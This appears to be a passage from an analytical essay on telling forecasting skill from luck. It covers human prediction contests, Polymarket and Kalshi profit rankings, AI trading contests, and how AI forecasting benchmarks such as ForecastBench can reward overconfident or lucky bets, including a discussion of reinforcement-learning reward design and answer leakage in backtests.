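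He also mentions luck. A few days before entering, he had talked to some people from the Philippines who were surprisingly enthusiastic about Bongbong Marcos, and he suspects this made him more confident than most entrants that Marcos would be elected. The podcaster Soroush Pour treats the win as a much clearer sign of ability, introducing Kupyn in *When will AGI arrive?* as having proved himself "a world-class forecaster".

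### An entrant who announced his overconfidence

Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth, was more explicit in a message that he wrote in the space for his pseudonym and that Astral Codex Ten printed in full. He said he had decided to be overconfident because Alexander had promised the winner "eternal glory", though this made his expected score slightly worse than if he had given his true probabilities. The entry form had said there was no strategic advantage in giving anything but honest predictions, and he called that claim "totally false". He said he would have been honest if Alexander had asked.

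Kupyn explained his strategy after winning, when it is easy to remember a lucky guess as a plan. Stein-Perlman described his strategy before anyone knew the results. However, Alexander quoted him because he came eighth, and would not have quoted someone who did the same thing and came 400th.

Other top entrants described very different approaches. Two people, known as Skerry and PPV, shared third place. Skerry put more weight than most on "no change" and thought this had worked well, because the dramatic news of 2022 directly affected at most three questions. PPV mostly stayed close to the published forecasts when in doubt, corrected for what looked like recency bias, and skipped many questions.

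They shared third place because an entrant found mistakes in how the organisers had resolved some questions. One of these questions was whether a member of Joe Biden's cabinet would resign. The organisers had said No, but a science adviser who resigned technically counted. The organisers decided to award prizes under both sets of answers, so seven people took the top five places. Kupyn stayed first either way, but a few people who had been very confident on the disputed questions moved by a few dozen places.

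The organisers also published an anonymised dataset, which could help identify some of the gamblers who lost. An analyst could look for entrants who made bold forecasts on several related questions, including those who bet against an invasion, and see where they finished. But the forecasts alone wouldn't show whether an entrant was gambling or believed them.

One entrant in the 2023 contest wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that some overconfidence is the best way to come first, but that they had ignored this. They said they had also ignored the incentive to bet against anything that would probably stop Alexander from paying the prize, such as a nuclear war.

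### Basketball, where no single event decides everything

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at Battelle, won a 2017 contest to forecast the US men's college basketball tournament. Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts data science competitions, ran the contest. He beat more than 440 other competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*.

Because nobody knows in advance which of the 68 teams in the NCAA basketball tournament will meet, entrants have to give a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings (Arfa and Femiano, 2015, *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit*). At most 67 of those games take place, and entrants get a log score for each game played.

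Landgraf described his method in an interview quoted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017). He built one model of who would win each game and another of what his rivals would submit, using entries from the 2015 contest. He then simulated the tournament and everyone's entries 10,000 times and looked for the submission that most often finished in the top five, the places that won prizes.

Landgraf's model of the games produced a range of plausible probabilities. An honest entrant would submit the averages, but Landgraf drew many pairs of entries at random from that range and kept the pair that reached the top five most often. He estimated that this pair gave him a 25% chance of a prize, compared with 15% if he had submitted the averages.

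Some of that improvement probably came from having two entries. Suppose the two finalists are evenly matched. One entry can give the first team a 95% chance of winning, and the other can give the second team 95%. One of them is certain to gain 0.64 nats over an honest 50% forecast. The other loses 2.3 nats, but this doesn't matter if only the better entry counts.

The win is weak evidence of how well the method worked, because Landgraf estimated that a prize was only 1.7 times as likely with his chosen entries as with the honest entry. His estimates also depend on his model of the competition. He found that the model matched the real 2016 leaderboard well, but that more people got very good scores in 2017 than it had predicted. The score needed for fifth place was about what he expected in both years.

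Kupyn needed only one opinion about one event, like a bettor in the biased-coin example. Landgraf had to forecast a whole tournament, and no single opinion could have improved his forecasts for all of it. If a team is much stronger than people think, this affects all of its own games but has little effect on most other games. He therefore had to search for a good combination of many departures from his honest forecasts.

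Landgraf entered again in 2018, when only the top three won prizes, and worked with a colleague to improve the search. He told Battelle that he had about a 4% chance of finishing in the top three.

### Betting against everyone else's portfolio

The overall winner of M6, a year-long financial forecasting competition that began in March 2022, also chose his strategy according to his rank. M6 had two parts, both covering the same 100 stocks and funds. In one, teams forecast how each asset would perform relative to the others over the next four weeks. In the other, they submitted an investment portfolio every four weeks, and the organisers ranked them by their returns relative to risk. The team with the best average rank across the two parts won overall.

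In *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios*, Filip Staněk (2024) explains how he came fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment, which was enough for first place overall. His forecasts were good at identifying which assets would be volatile, but not which would go up, so he used the investment part to improve his rank.

Most teams mainly held long positions, which gain when prices rise. Staněk did too for the first four rounds. When it became clear that this wouldn't get him a top place, he took short positions, which gain when prices fall, in ten of the 100 assets. His ranking kept getting worse, so in the eighth round he shorted all 100. Prices happened to fall, and he rose sharply on the leaderboard. He then went back to long positions in all 100 for the last four rounds, so that his returns would move with his rivals' and make it harder for them to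 overtake him.

Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so shorting all of them is a bet on one shared uncertainty. In this respect M6 was more like the 2022 contest than like basketball. But Staněk gambled with his portfolio and didn't need to misreport any probabilities.

A second paper, Staněk's *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024), simulated competitions with 163 teams to see how well such a strategy works. The table compares four kinds of entrant. The score is the competition's measure of return relative to risk, and higher is better.

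| Portfolio | Average score | Chance of first place | Chance of top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix of long and short positions | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal long positions in everything | 6.37 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Chosen with some real ability to predict returns | 11.76 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
| Chosen to maximise the chance of first place | −6.78 | 1.9% | 12.6% |

The rank-seeking entrant loses money on average but comes first slightly more often than the entrant who can predict returns. The strategy that produces the extra wins also makes finishing last much more likely. An entrant who holds everything has a better average score than the random investor but wins much less often, because other teams' portfolios are too similar.

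M6 also provides evidence about gamblers who lost, because Staněk had every team's portfolio. Teams that shorted heavily were unusually common at both the top and the bottom of the leaderboard. Over the whole year, about 11% of teams with a below-median share of long positions reached the top ten, compared with about 1% of the others. The pattern held even in the last quarter, when a portfolio with equal long positions in every asset did well.

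Some of the short sellers may have sold short because they expected prices to fall, not to improve their rank. Either way, a team whose portfolio differed from the others had a better chance of finishing near the top or bottom.

Staněk also found no sign that the teams' results varied more than they would if everyone had the same expected score (p = 0.926). Differences in skill might still exist, since a year is too short to reveal them reliably. In the simulations, the entrant with real predictive ability reached the top ten only 15% of the time.

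He attributes his investment rank mostly to chance. He estimates that choosing positions strategically could have raised his chance of an investment rank good enough to win overall from 12% to at most 19%.

### Whether top finishers do well again

Five of the top 15 entrants of 2022 entered again in 2023, when about 3,300 people answered 50 questions. On average they scored in the 88th percentile, around 395th place, according to Scott Alexander's *Who Predicted 2023?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). They should have been about average if their 2022 results had been only luck. The median superforecaster was in the 70th percentile. Alexander concludes that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and that luck accounts for the rest of their success.

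That reading seems sensible, but it is based on only five people who chose to come back. Alexander doesn't name them, so we can't tell from the average how Kupyn or others who aimed for a high rank did. Someone who makes a new extreme bet each year should have very uneven results, which an average would hide.

A few people have done well repeatedly. Ezra Karger came seventh in 2022 and fourth in 2023, when he entered a version of the contest that allowed unlimited research and let entrants see other people's forecasts. The method he described shows no sign of gambling. He started with prediction markets and the forecasts of superforecasters whose answers about stocks and Bitcoin seemed sensible, then adjusted the results where he strongly disagreed.

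Peter Wildeford came 20th in 2022. In 2023 he came 65th in the main contest and 12th in the version with unlimited research. He then came first out of 2,975 people in the 2025 contest, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) notes that he regularly makes the top 20 or so. Luck alone explains this record poorly, even though Alexander singled him out after seeing the results.

Exact positions are less reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* reports that the 2023 scoring rules were ambiguous and that applying them another way produced different winners. In the version with unlimited research, the second method moved Karger from fourth to first and Wildeford from 12th to second. In the main contest, it moved an entrant called Adam from eighth to first. Adam had the best score of anyone who answered all 50 questions, which suggests that the two methods treated skipped questions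 differently.

Even good forecasters can do badly in a contest. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists one forecaster's results in a series of contests. They came second out of 838 in late 2023, 552nd out of 709 in the next quarter, and 17th out of 1,002 in the quarter after that.

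## Profit rankings in prediction markets

In a scored tournament, the organiser usually gives every question about the same weight. In a prediction market, traders choose both a side and a stake, and those who stake more are more likely to finish near the top or the bottom.

Markets also penalise gambling less. In the biased-coin example, always forecasting 2/3 worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.028 per question. Suppose instead that traders can buy Yes on each question for 50 cents, the fair price for anyone who can't see the coin. A trader who spreads all their money evenly over Yes contracts on 100 questions gains about 33% on average if the coin favours Yes, and loses about 33% if it favours No. Before fees, their expected profit is zero, the same as if they had stayed out of the market.

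### How much to stake

Traders who follow the Kelly rule stake the share of their wealth that makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a contract costs c and the trader thinks it has a probability p of paying $1, this share is (p − c)/(1 − c). A trader who thinks a $0.50 contract has a 60% chance of paying $1 would stake 0.10/0.50, or 20% of their wealth.

At that price, a win multiplies the trader's wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the trader makes five independent bets and wins three, the expected number with a 60% chance of winning each, their wealth grows to 1.2³ × 0.8² = 1.11 times what it was. The table compares this with larger stakes on the same five bets.

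| Share staked each time | Average final wealth | After three wins and two losses | After five wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.22 | 1.11 | 2.49 |
| 40% | 1.47 | 0.99 | 5.38 |
| 100% | 2.49 | 0 | 32 |

Larger stakes raise the average profit, but only because a few very lucky traders win so much. A trader who stakes everything on each bet has a 92% chance of going broke within five bets, even though they are right about the odds.

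### Survivors and the case for profit rankings

Suppose 100 traders know nothing and stake all their money each round on fair coin flips. About 50 survive the first round, 25 survive the second, and three survive the fifth. Those three now have 32 times their starting money and take the top three places on the leaderboard, although the group as a whole has made no profit.

A skilled trader who follows the Kelly rule and is right 60% of the time would have only about 2.5 times their starting money even after five wins in a row. So this trader can come first only if all 100 gamblers go broke, which happens about 4% of the time.

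More rounds solve this problem. After ten rounds, there is only a 9% chance that any of the 100 gamblers has money left, while the Kelly trader has typically gained 22%. After 100 rounds, the Kelly trader typically has about 7.5 times their starting money. The best argument for ranking people by profit is that repeated betting tends to bankrupt gamblers. Ryan Kupyn could gamble in the 2022 forecasting contest because coming last was no worse for him than coming second, but traders who come last in a real-money market lose their money.

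Another advantage of profit, as *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes, is that nobody can earn much by agreeing with the crowd about easy questions. A trader who buys at 99 cents and is right has shown almost no skill, while one who is repeatedly right when buying at 20 cents must know something the crowd doesn't.

The more gamblers there are, the more will survive repeated betting by luck. Jia and Sun (2026) examined 1,541,104 Polymarket accounts in *Beyond Profit Rankings*. If that many people repeatedly staked everything on fair coin flips, about 1,500 would survive ten rounds, and one or two would survive 20 and have about a million times their original money. Of the actual accounts, 69% lost money, and the top 1% took 89% of the profits. Either a crowd of gamblers or a few skilled traders with a lot of capital could produce figures like these.

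Traders who go broke can also open a new account with a clean record. Experience doesn't seem to prevent bad betting. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found losses on longshots (contracts on unlikely outcomes) among Polymarket accounts at every level of experience.

### When one event settles many contracts

Repeated betting removes gamblers only if the bets are separate. Suppose a trader can buy five contracts at 50 cents each and gives each a 60% chance of paying out. If the trader applies the Kelly rule to one contract at a time, they will stake 20% of their money on each, or all of it in total. If the same election decides all five, the trader has a 40% chance of losing everything.

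The stakes are spread over five contracts but amount to one bet. To size them correctly, the trader has to apply the Kelly rule to the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of outcomes. The best stake is 4% of the bankroll on each contract (20% in total) if all five always resolve the same way, and about 16.5% on each if they are independent and resolve at the same time.

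A French trader known as Théo made the most famous bets of this kind, backing Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024. Three days before the election, *The French ‘whale’ who made massive pro-Trump bets* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) put his stakes at about $30 million. Fortune (2024) reported that one of his accounts had $13.8 million on Trump to win. His accounts had also bet that a Republican would win both the presidency and the popular vote, that Kamala Harris would lose the popular vote, and that the Democrats would lose Michigan. A single national swing toward the Democrats could have made him lose all of these bets.

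Observers first thought Théo had four accounts and had made $48 million. Chainalysis, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, then found more accounts that seemed to be his. The Block reported nine accounts and nearly $79 million, and Free Malaysia Today's *Gambler hits US$85mil jackpot betting on Trump win* (2024) reported 11 accounts and $85 million. A leaderboard that ranks accounts could therefore count one man's bet on one election as 11 separate successes.

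Théo did have reasons for his bet. According to Entrepreneur, he told the Wall Street Journal that polls were skewed towards Harris, partly because some Trump supporters didn't want to admit their preference. But his profit is weak evidence that he was right to be so confident. If a contract costs 50 cents and the price is fair, someone who guesses wins half the time, while someone who knows the result always wins. One win therefore at most doubles the odds that a trader knew rather than guessed, whether they staked $50 or $50 million. The popular vote bets are a little more impressive, because Trump could have won the presidency without winning the popular vote.

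*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) looked at whether traders who profited from the 2024 election were better forecasters. Traders in Republican areas might have made more money because they understood the election better, or just because they bought more Trump contracts. If they were better forecasters, an area's 2020 vote should help predict its traders' profits. But among areas that voted the same way in 2024, traders in those that were more Republican in 2020 earned less. Profits were higher where the vote had shifted towards Trump, which is where the buyers of Trump contracts lived, and those buyers made money whether or not they had overpaid.

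### A play-money contest on Manifold

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, hosted a tournament in 2022–23 for two think tanks, the Salem Center and the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology (CSPI). Manifold wrote in its announcement that it hoped people could prove themselves exceptional forecasters. The 999 entrants each got $1,000 in play money, so those who went bankrupt lost no real money. The winners would interview for a well-paid research fellowship.

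Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) concludes, mainly from the runner-up's account, that accuracy did little to separate the top entrants, because everyone in the top 20 was very accurate. The best of them also reacted quickly to news, sometimes with bots, argued over the exact wording of questions, and predicted what other traders would do.

They also preferred markets that would resolve soon, so that they could reinvest their winnings. Someone who makes 10% every month has 3.1 times their starting money after a year, while someone who makes 50% on a single year-long contract has 1.5 times. A profit ranking therefore gives traders a reason to neglect distant questions, even ones they know a lot about.

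Entrants who were behind had a reason to bet against the leader's positions, because copying the leader would keep them behind whatever happened. The winner of the M6 financial competition reasoned similarly when he bet on falling prices.

The results don't suggest that luck decided everything. The winner, known as zubbybadger, had already made more than $150,000 on PredictIt, a real-money market. The runner-up said he had no experience of prediction markets. Even so, according to Astral Codex Ten, traditional forecasting tournaments are better at finding superforecasters.

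### Whether top traders keep winning

Several groups have used Polymarket's public transaction records to separate skill from luck. Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the method Gómez-Cram's group used. For each account, the group kept the size, price and time of every trade but chose at random whether the trader had bought or sold. They did this 10,000 times and counted a trader as skilled if the real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

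The method switched the direction of all of an account's trades on one event together, so someone like Théo would get credit for one correct call on the election, not a dozen. It also required at least ten events, so it couldn't label anyone skilled because of one big win.

About 3% of Polymarket accounts passed a test for skill. Another 29% made money without passing, and these lucky winners took 69% of all gains. Even among the most profitable accounts, only 12% passed, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*. A high leaderboard rank is therefore a poor sign of skill by this measure.

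The researchers also randomly divided the events into two sets. Of the accounts that looked skilled on one set, 44% looked skilled on the other, compared with about 10% in similar studies of fund managers. Luck alone should give about 5%, so at least some of these traders are probably skilled. But a random division doesn't rule out luck on an uncertainty that affects both sets. If cryptocurrency prices rise for a year, for example, someone who always bets on higher prices can do well in both.

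Dividing the events by date is a harder test, though a long trend can still affect both periods. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied this test to contracts on whether something will happen by one of several deadlines. It split each trader's profit into a part from predicting whether the event would happen and a part from predicting when. Almost no traders showed real skill at predicting whether events would happen, but an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% were skilled at predicting when. Of the accounts that did significantly well on timing in the earlier half, 22.5% did so again in the later half, compared with 9% of other accounts.

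In Jia and Sun's simulations, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the apparent discoveries of skilled traders were false when linked events were treated as independent. With a test that correctly accounted for the links, the figure was below 1%.

They also followed about 1,100 promising accounts from week to week. Those that made money one week had 2.6 times the odds of making money the next. But much of this difference came from accounts that had made neither a profit nor a loss. Without those accounts, knowing one week's result improved the Brier score for forecasting the next week's result only from 0.2480 to 0.2459.

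In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analyzed 588 million trades and found that traders' performance persisted modestly from month to month, but warned that this may reflect which traders stay in the sample rather than skill. They also found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders tend to accept existing offers.

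Trading and forecasting are different skills. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a study by Joshua Della Vedova in which more accurate traders were not more profitable. They were usually right because they bought after the news had moved the price. Someone who only buys fairly priced contracts at 95 cents will, on average, be right 95% of the time and make no profit.

Jia and Sun tried to profit from the leaderboard by automatically copying successful accounts. In 283 simulated purchases, they made about $44. One trade on the cryptocurrency Ethereum made $56, so without it they would have lost $12. They also made 20 purchases with real money and lost $3.

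### AI trading contests

Some AI contests rank language models by profit. In the first season of Alpha Arena, which ended in November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 each. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with $12,231, DeepSeek came second with $10,489, and the other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money. The models could bet on rising or falling prices and could use leverage to take positions larger than their capital. Cryptocurrency prices tend to move together, so a few weeks of trading may amount to only a few separate bets. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the contest's organisers, warns that early successes might be luck.

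A Qwen model also won a later six-week contest, gaining nearly 10%, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. A DeepSeek model came last, losing 15%. At least eight models took part, so a model that had won the first contest by luck would have had at most a one in eight chance of winning again. The second win is therefore weak evidence that Qwen's first win was due to skill.

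In Prediction Arena, six models each traded with $10,000 of real money on Kalshi, a US prediction market, from January to March 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31%. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% in early February but finished down 20%, behind Zhipu's GLM-4.7. The same six models could also trade on Polymarket for a month. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades there, and its 0% return was the best of the six.

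Zhang and colleagues limited each model to staking 15% of its account on any one market so that a single lucky bet wouldn't decide the result. They acknowledge that this also restricts bets on underpriced contracts. For example, if a contract costs 60 cents and has a 90% chance of paying $1, the Kelly stake is 75% of the account. The limit applies to each market, not each event, so a model could still stake its whole account on seven contracts that depend on the same election.

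### Large profits from AI forecasters

Two founders of AI forecasting companies describe much larger profits in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). One told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and the other said their system was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander says the second result could be luck, but he believes both founders.

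If prices are fair, no betting strategy can have more than a 1 in M chance of multiplying a trader's money by M, because otherwise the trader's average final wealth would be more than they started with. The coin-flip gamblers reach this limit exactly, with a 1 in 32 chance of multiplying their money by 32.

Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000, so about 57,000 people would have to try before one could be expected to succeed by luck. There are far fewer AI forecasting companies than that. If no other money went into the account, the system almost certainly found mispriced contracts. But it might have done this by reacting to news faster than other traders, or by spotting related contracts whose prices were inconsistent, rather than by making better forecasts.

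By the same reasoning, luck could produce a 25% gain up to 80% of the time, so that result is weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because the company said it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins, and because its stock portfolio was market-neutral. A market-neutral portfolio balances bets on rising and falling prices so that a general rise in the market doesn't help it. This removes the biggest uncertainty that stocks share, though the portfolio could still depend on a smaller one, such as whether technology companies do better than banks.

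## AI forecasting benchmarks

AI benchmarks mostly rank forecasters by score, so a model that makes extreme bets risks its rank but no money. Paleka and colleagues argue that such rankings can put overconfident models at the top, because the outcomes of questions about the same period share causes.

Adding more questions may not help, since an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly all of them at once. One example question, asked in September 2024, is whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments in 2025, and the answer depends partly on who wins the presidential election.

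Suppose the election is a toss-up, and collection has a 90% chance of resuming under a Republican president and a 20% chance under a Democratic one. The honest forecast is 55%. The table shows expected Brier scores over many questions like this one (lower is better).

| Model | Republican wins | Democrat wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (55%) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Assumes a Republican win (90%) | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
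| Assumes a Democratic win (20%) | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

Suppose a company tests several models of each kind and adopts the one with the best average score, 0.09. That model assumed a Republican win. If it makes a similar bet on the next election, the company should expect a score of about 0.37, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which the top score in a large field is usually partly due to luck and so overstates how well the winner will do next time.

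This can happen without any model gambling on purpose, as long as the models have different biases and someone picks the luckiest. A large field may even include a model that was lucky several times. If 173 models each picked sides at random on seven even-odds uncertainties, there would be a 74% chance that at least one got all seven right.

### Whether AI models bet this way

In 2025, Paleka and colleagues had no evidence that models were betting this way. They called it unclear because the models of the time weren't very consistent. A model gains little from such bets if it assumes a Republican president when asked about student loans and a Democratic one when asked about tariffs.

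A model's inconsistency does little to stop a developer from gambling, because the developer could tell the model in every prompt who will win. Developers have also made models more consistent for good reasons. Bridgewater's system, for example, became more accurate by revising its forecasts of related questions together.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of the site's contests for AI forecasters, most winning developers describe averaging several forecasts, recalibrating the result and limiting how high or low it can go. These methods make extreme forecasts on single questions less likely. But a forecaster can still bet on the same outcome across many questions, because if every run assumes the same election result, the average will reflect that assumption.

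Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, could also produce overconfident forecasters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a die roll. The correct probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but if the die lands on six, a model would have received a higher reward for saying 100%.

Luck should cancel out over many independent questions if the reward is a proper score, but GRPO, a common training method, can prevent this. The model answers the same question many times, and GRPO adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

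Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of the model's answers are 80% and half are 100%. The Brier score of the 100% answers is better by 0.04 if the event happens and worse by 0.36 if it doesn't, so the 80% answers are better on average. But after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the better half always gets +1 and the worse half −1, whatever the margin. The 100% answers therefore get +1 four times out of five, and training favours them. A two-person contest for a single prize creates the same incentive. Leaving out the division restores the incentive to report the true probability.

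Levy also tested how well a small model learns from noisy outcomes, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, he rewarded the model for getting the answer right. In another, he treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a random Yes or No with that chance, and rewarded the model for predicting the result. He ran the noisy version twice, changing only the random draws. The results of one run were closer to those from training on the exact answers, and the results of the other were closer to those from training with no useful feedback.

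He therefore trained his main forecasting model to match Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. If the price is 80%, an answer of 80% always gets the best reward, so the model can't benefit from a lucky guess. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, ended up closer to market prices than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But closeness to prices measures agreement with the crowd, and this training doesn't reward a model for recognizing when the crowd is wrong.

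Training on outcomes also has the same problem as fitting an extremizing exponent to questions that share an uncertainty. The model can learn how that uncertainty happened to resolve and apply that to new questions. For example, a model trained on a few years of rising stock prices could learn to expect rises and become an extreme bettor without anyone intending it.

### Tests on questions that have already resolved

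Developers often don't want to wait for questions to resolve, so they use backtesting, in which they ask a model about past events and try to hide what happened. If the model learns one important fact it shouldn't know, it can score as well as a lucky extreme bettor.

Paleka and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's instructions to Claude, in its consumer app, included the fact that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025. Using that version to backtest forecasts from September 2024 would give the model the election result and an advantage on every question that depended on it. Search engines can also leak information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, the results included an article about the Electoral College, which had little connection to that date until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

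Late resolution creates another kind of leak, because a backtest can only include questions that have already resolved. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers a model could deduce this way.

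### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench avoids these leaks by using only questions about future events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These "market questions" have included whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the other half, called "dataset questions", by filling in templates with data on subjects such as conflicts, share prices and the weather. One asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular swimming record a month later.

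The templates make the questions repetitive. Paleka and colleagues note that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in an early set came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. Most of these asked whether a country would have more of one type of event, such as riots, over 30 days than its average over the previous year, and others asked whether it would have more than ten times that average. Another 509 questions asked whether a share price or similar figure would rise, and 52 asked whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature than on the day forecasts were due.

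Repetitive questions aren't necessarily correlated. Riots in the Philippines and in Peru probably have little to do with each other, so the large number of conflict questions may be less of a problem than it seems. The share-price questions are more worrying. If the correlation between any two of the 509 outcomes were 0.2, and they all resolved on the same day, they would count as only about five independent questions. A single warm day could also settle most of the French weather questions.

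ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions. For a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the market scored 0.10 and a model scored 0.08, the model's adjusted score is −0.02. For dataset questions, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. The overall score gives equal weight to the market and dataset scores.

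This makes comparisons fairer but doesn't remove the advantage of an extreme bet, because everyone who answered a question has the same amount subtracted. In the biased-coin example, the market forecast would be 50%, and a bettor who guessed the coin correctly would beat it by 0.028 per question. The best forecasters on ForecastBench have had smaller edges. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, puts the leading AI system's edge over the market at 0.022 and the superforecasters' at 0.017.

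Real market questions leave less room for bets like this. According to Dominus, half of those on ForecastBench have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Many entrants also stay close to the price, which they can see when they forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Copying the price shows no skill, but it is the opposite of an extreme bet because the price should already average over the possible election results.

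### The reversal of spring 2026

ForecastBench publishes a preliminary leaderboard and a main one, the tournament leaderboard. A new system appears on the preliminary board once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and on the tournament board after 50 days. The preliminary board doesn't count market questions.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary board. By 13 April, only one was. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the March result "noise in a small sample". (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.)

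Noise is a plausible explanation. Suppose two forecasters differ by ten percentage points on every question, each with about even odds. After 225 independent questions, luck would typically move the gap between their average Brier scores by about 0.007. If the questions were correlated enough to be equivalent to only 25 independent ones, luck would typically move the gap by about 0.02. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters led the best AI model by the same amount, with scores of 0.081 and 0.101.

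The reversal shows that early rankings are unstable, but not that the DeepMind models were extreme bettors. Honest forecasters of similar ability also change places as questions resolve. The four models came from the same developer, so they may have made similar forecasts and risen and fallen together in the rankings.

A model's results would be better evidence of an extreme bet if its forecasts leaned the same way on many related questions, such as predicting that almost every share price would rise, and its score jumped when those questions resolved. ForecastBench publishes the forecasts it receives, so researchers could look for this pattern.

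The reversal didn't last either. By July, 17 submissions were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. The institute says its analysis suggests these early results are robust. That claim is hard to reconcile with what happened in spring for systems just above or below the superforecasters, but it is more believable for 17 submissions than for four from one company.

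### Parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the tournament leaderboard as well. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

The institute's test could not rule out that the systems were as accurate as superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but a test with too little data would also fail to find a difference.

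Cassi also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events. The table shows Dominus's figures for market questions in August, on the benchmark's 0-to-100 scale, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Market score |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Market price shown to forecasters, ten days older | 70.9 |
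| ForecastBench's own basic models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

The basic models would have done better by copying the price. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entries with enough data were significantly worse than the price they were given. None was significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests.

Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price significantly. Dominus considers it fair to report the uncorrected results for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as a benchmark in advance. But the institute singled out Cassi because it was already leading, largely on the same questions, so the winner's curse still applies. Dominus identifies 90 entries that may have no real edge in either direction. If they were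 independent and none had an edge, the chance that at least one would do as well as Cassi by luck would be up to 30%.

The superforecasters forecast only once, on 21 July 2024, and just 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Dominus estimates the uncertainty in their score by repeatedly drawing random samples of those questions, which treats them as independent. If several depended on the 2024 US election, the true uncertainty is larger than this estimate. The AI systems answered questions from many rounds, so their scores depend less on any single event than the superforecasters' score does.

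Scores on this scale also change even when nobody makes a new forecast. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their edge over the market hadn't changed. The scale depends on the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, which had become harder. Comparing the superforecasters' April score with Cassi's August score would therefore give the wrong winner.

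Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts by people who mostly worked alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts. The criticism is fair, and the institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's own counterexample is less convincing. It says superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by giving a 100% chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, when the market's probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but even if the correct probability was 92%, a forecaster who said 100% would have beaten the market 92% of the time. Good Judgment also says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions, which would be much better evidence if the record covers enough separate decisions.

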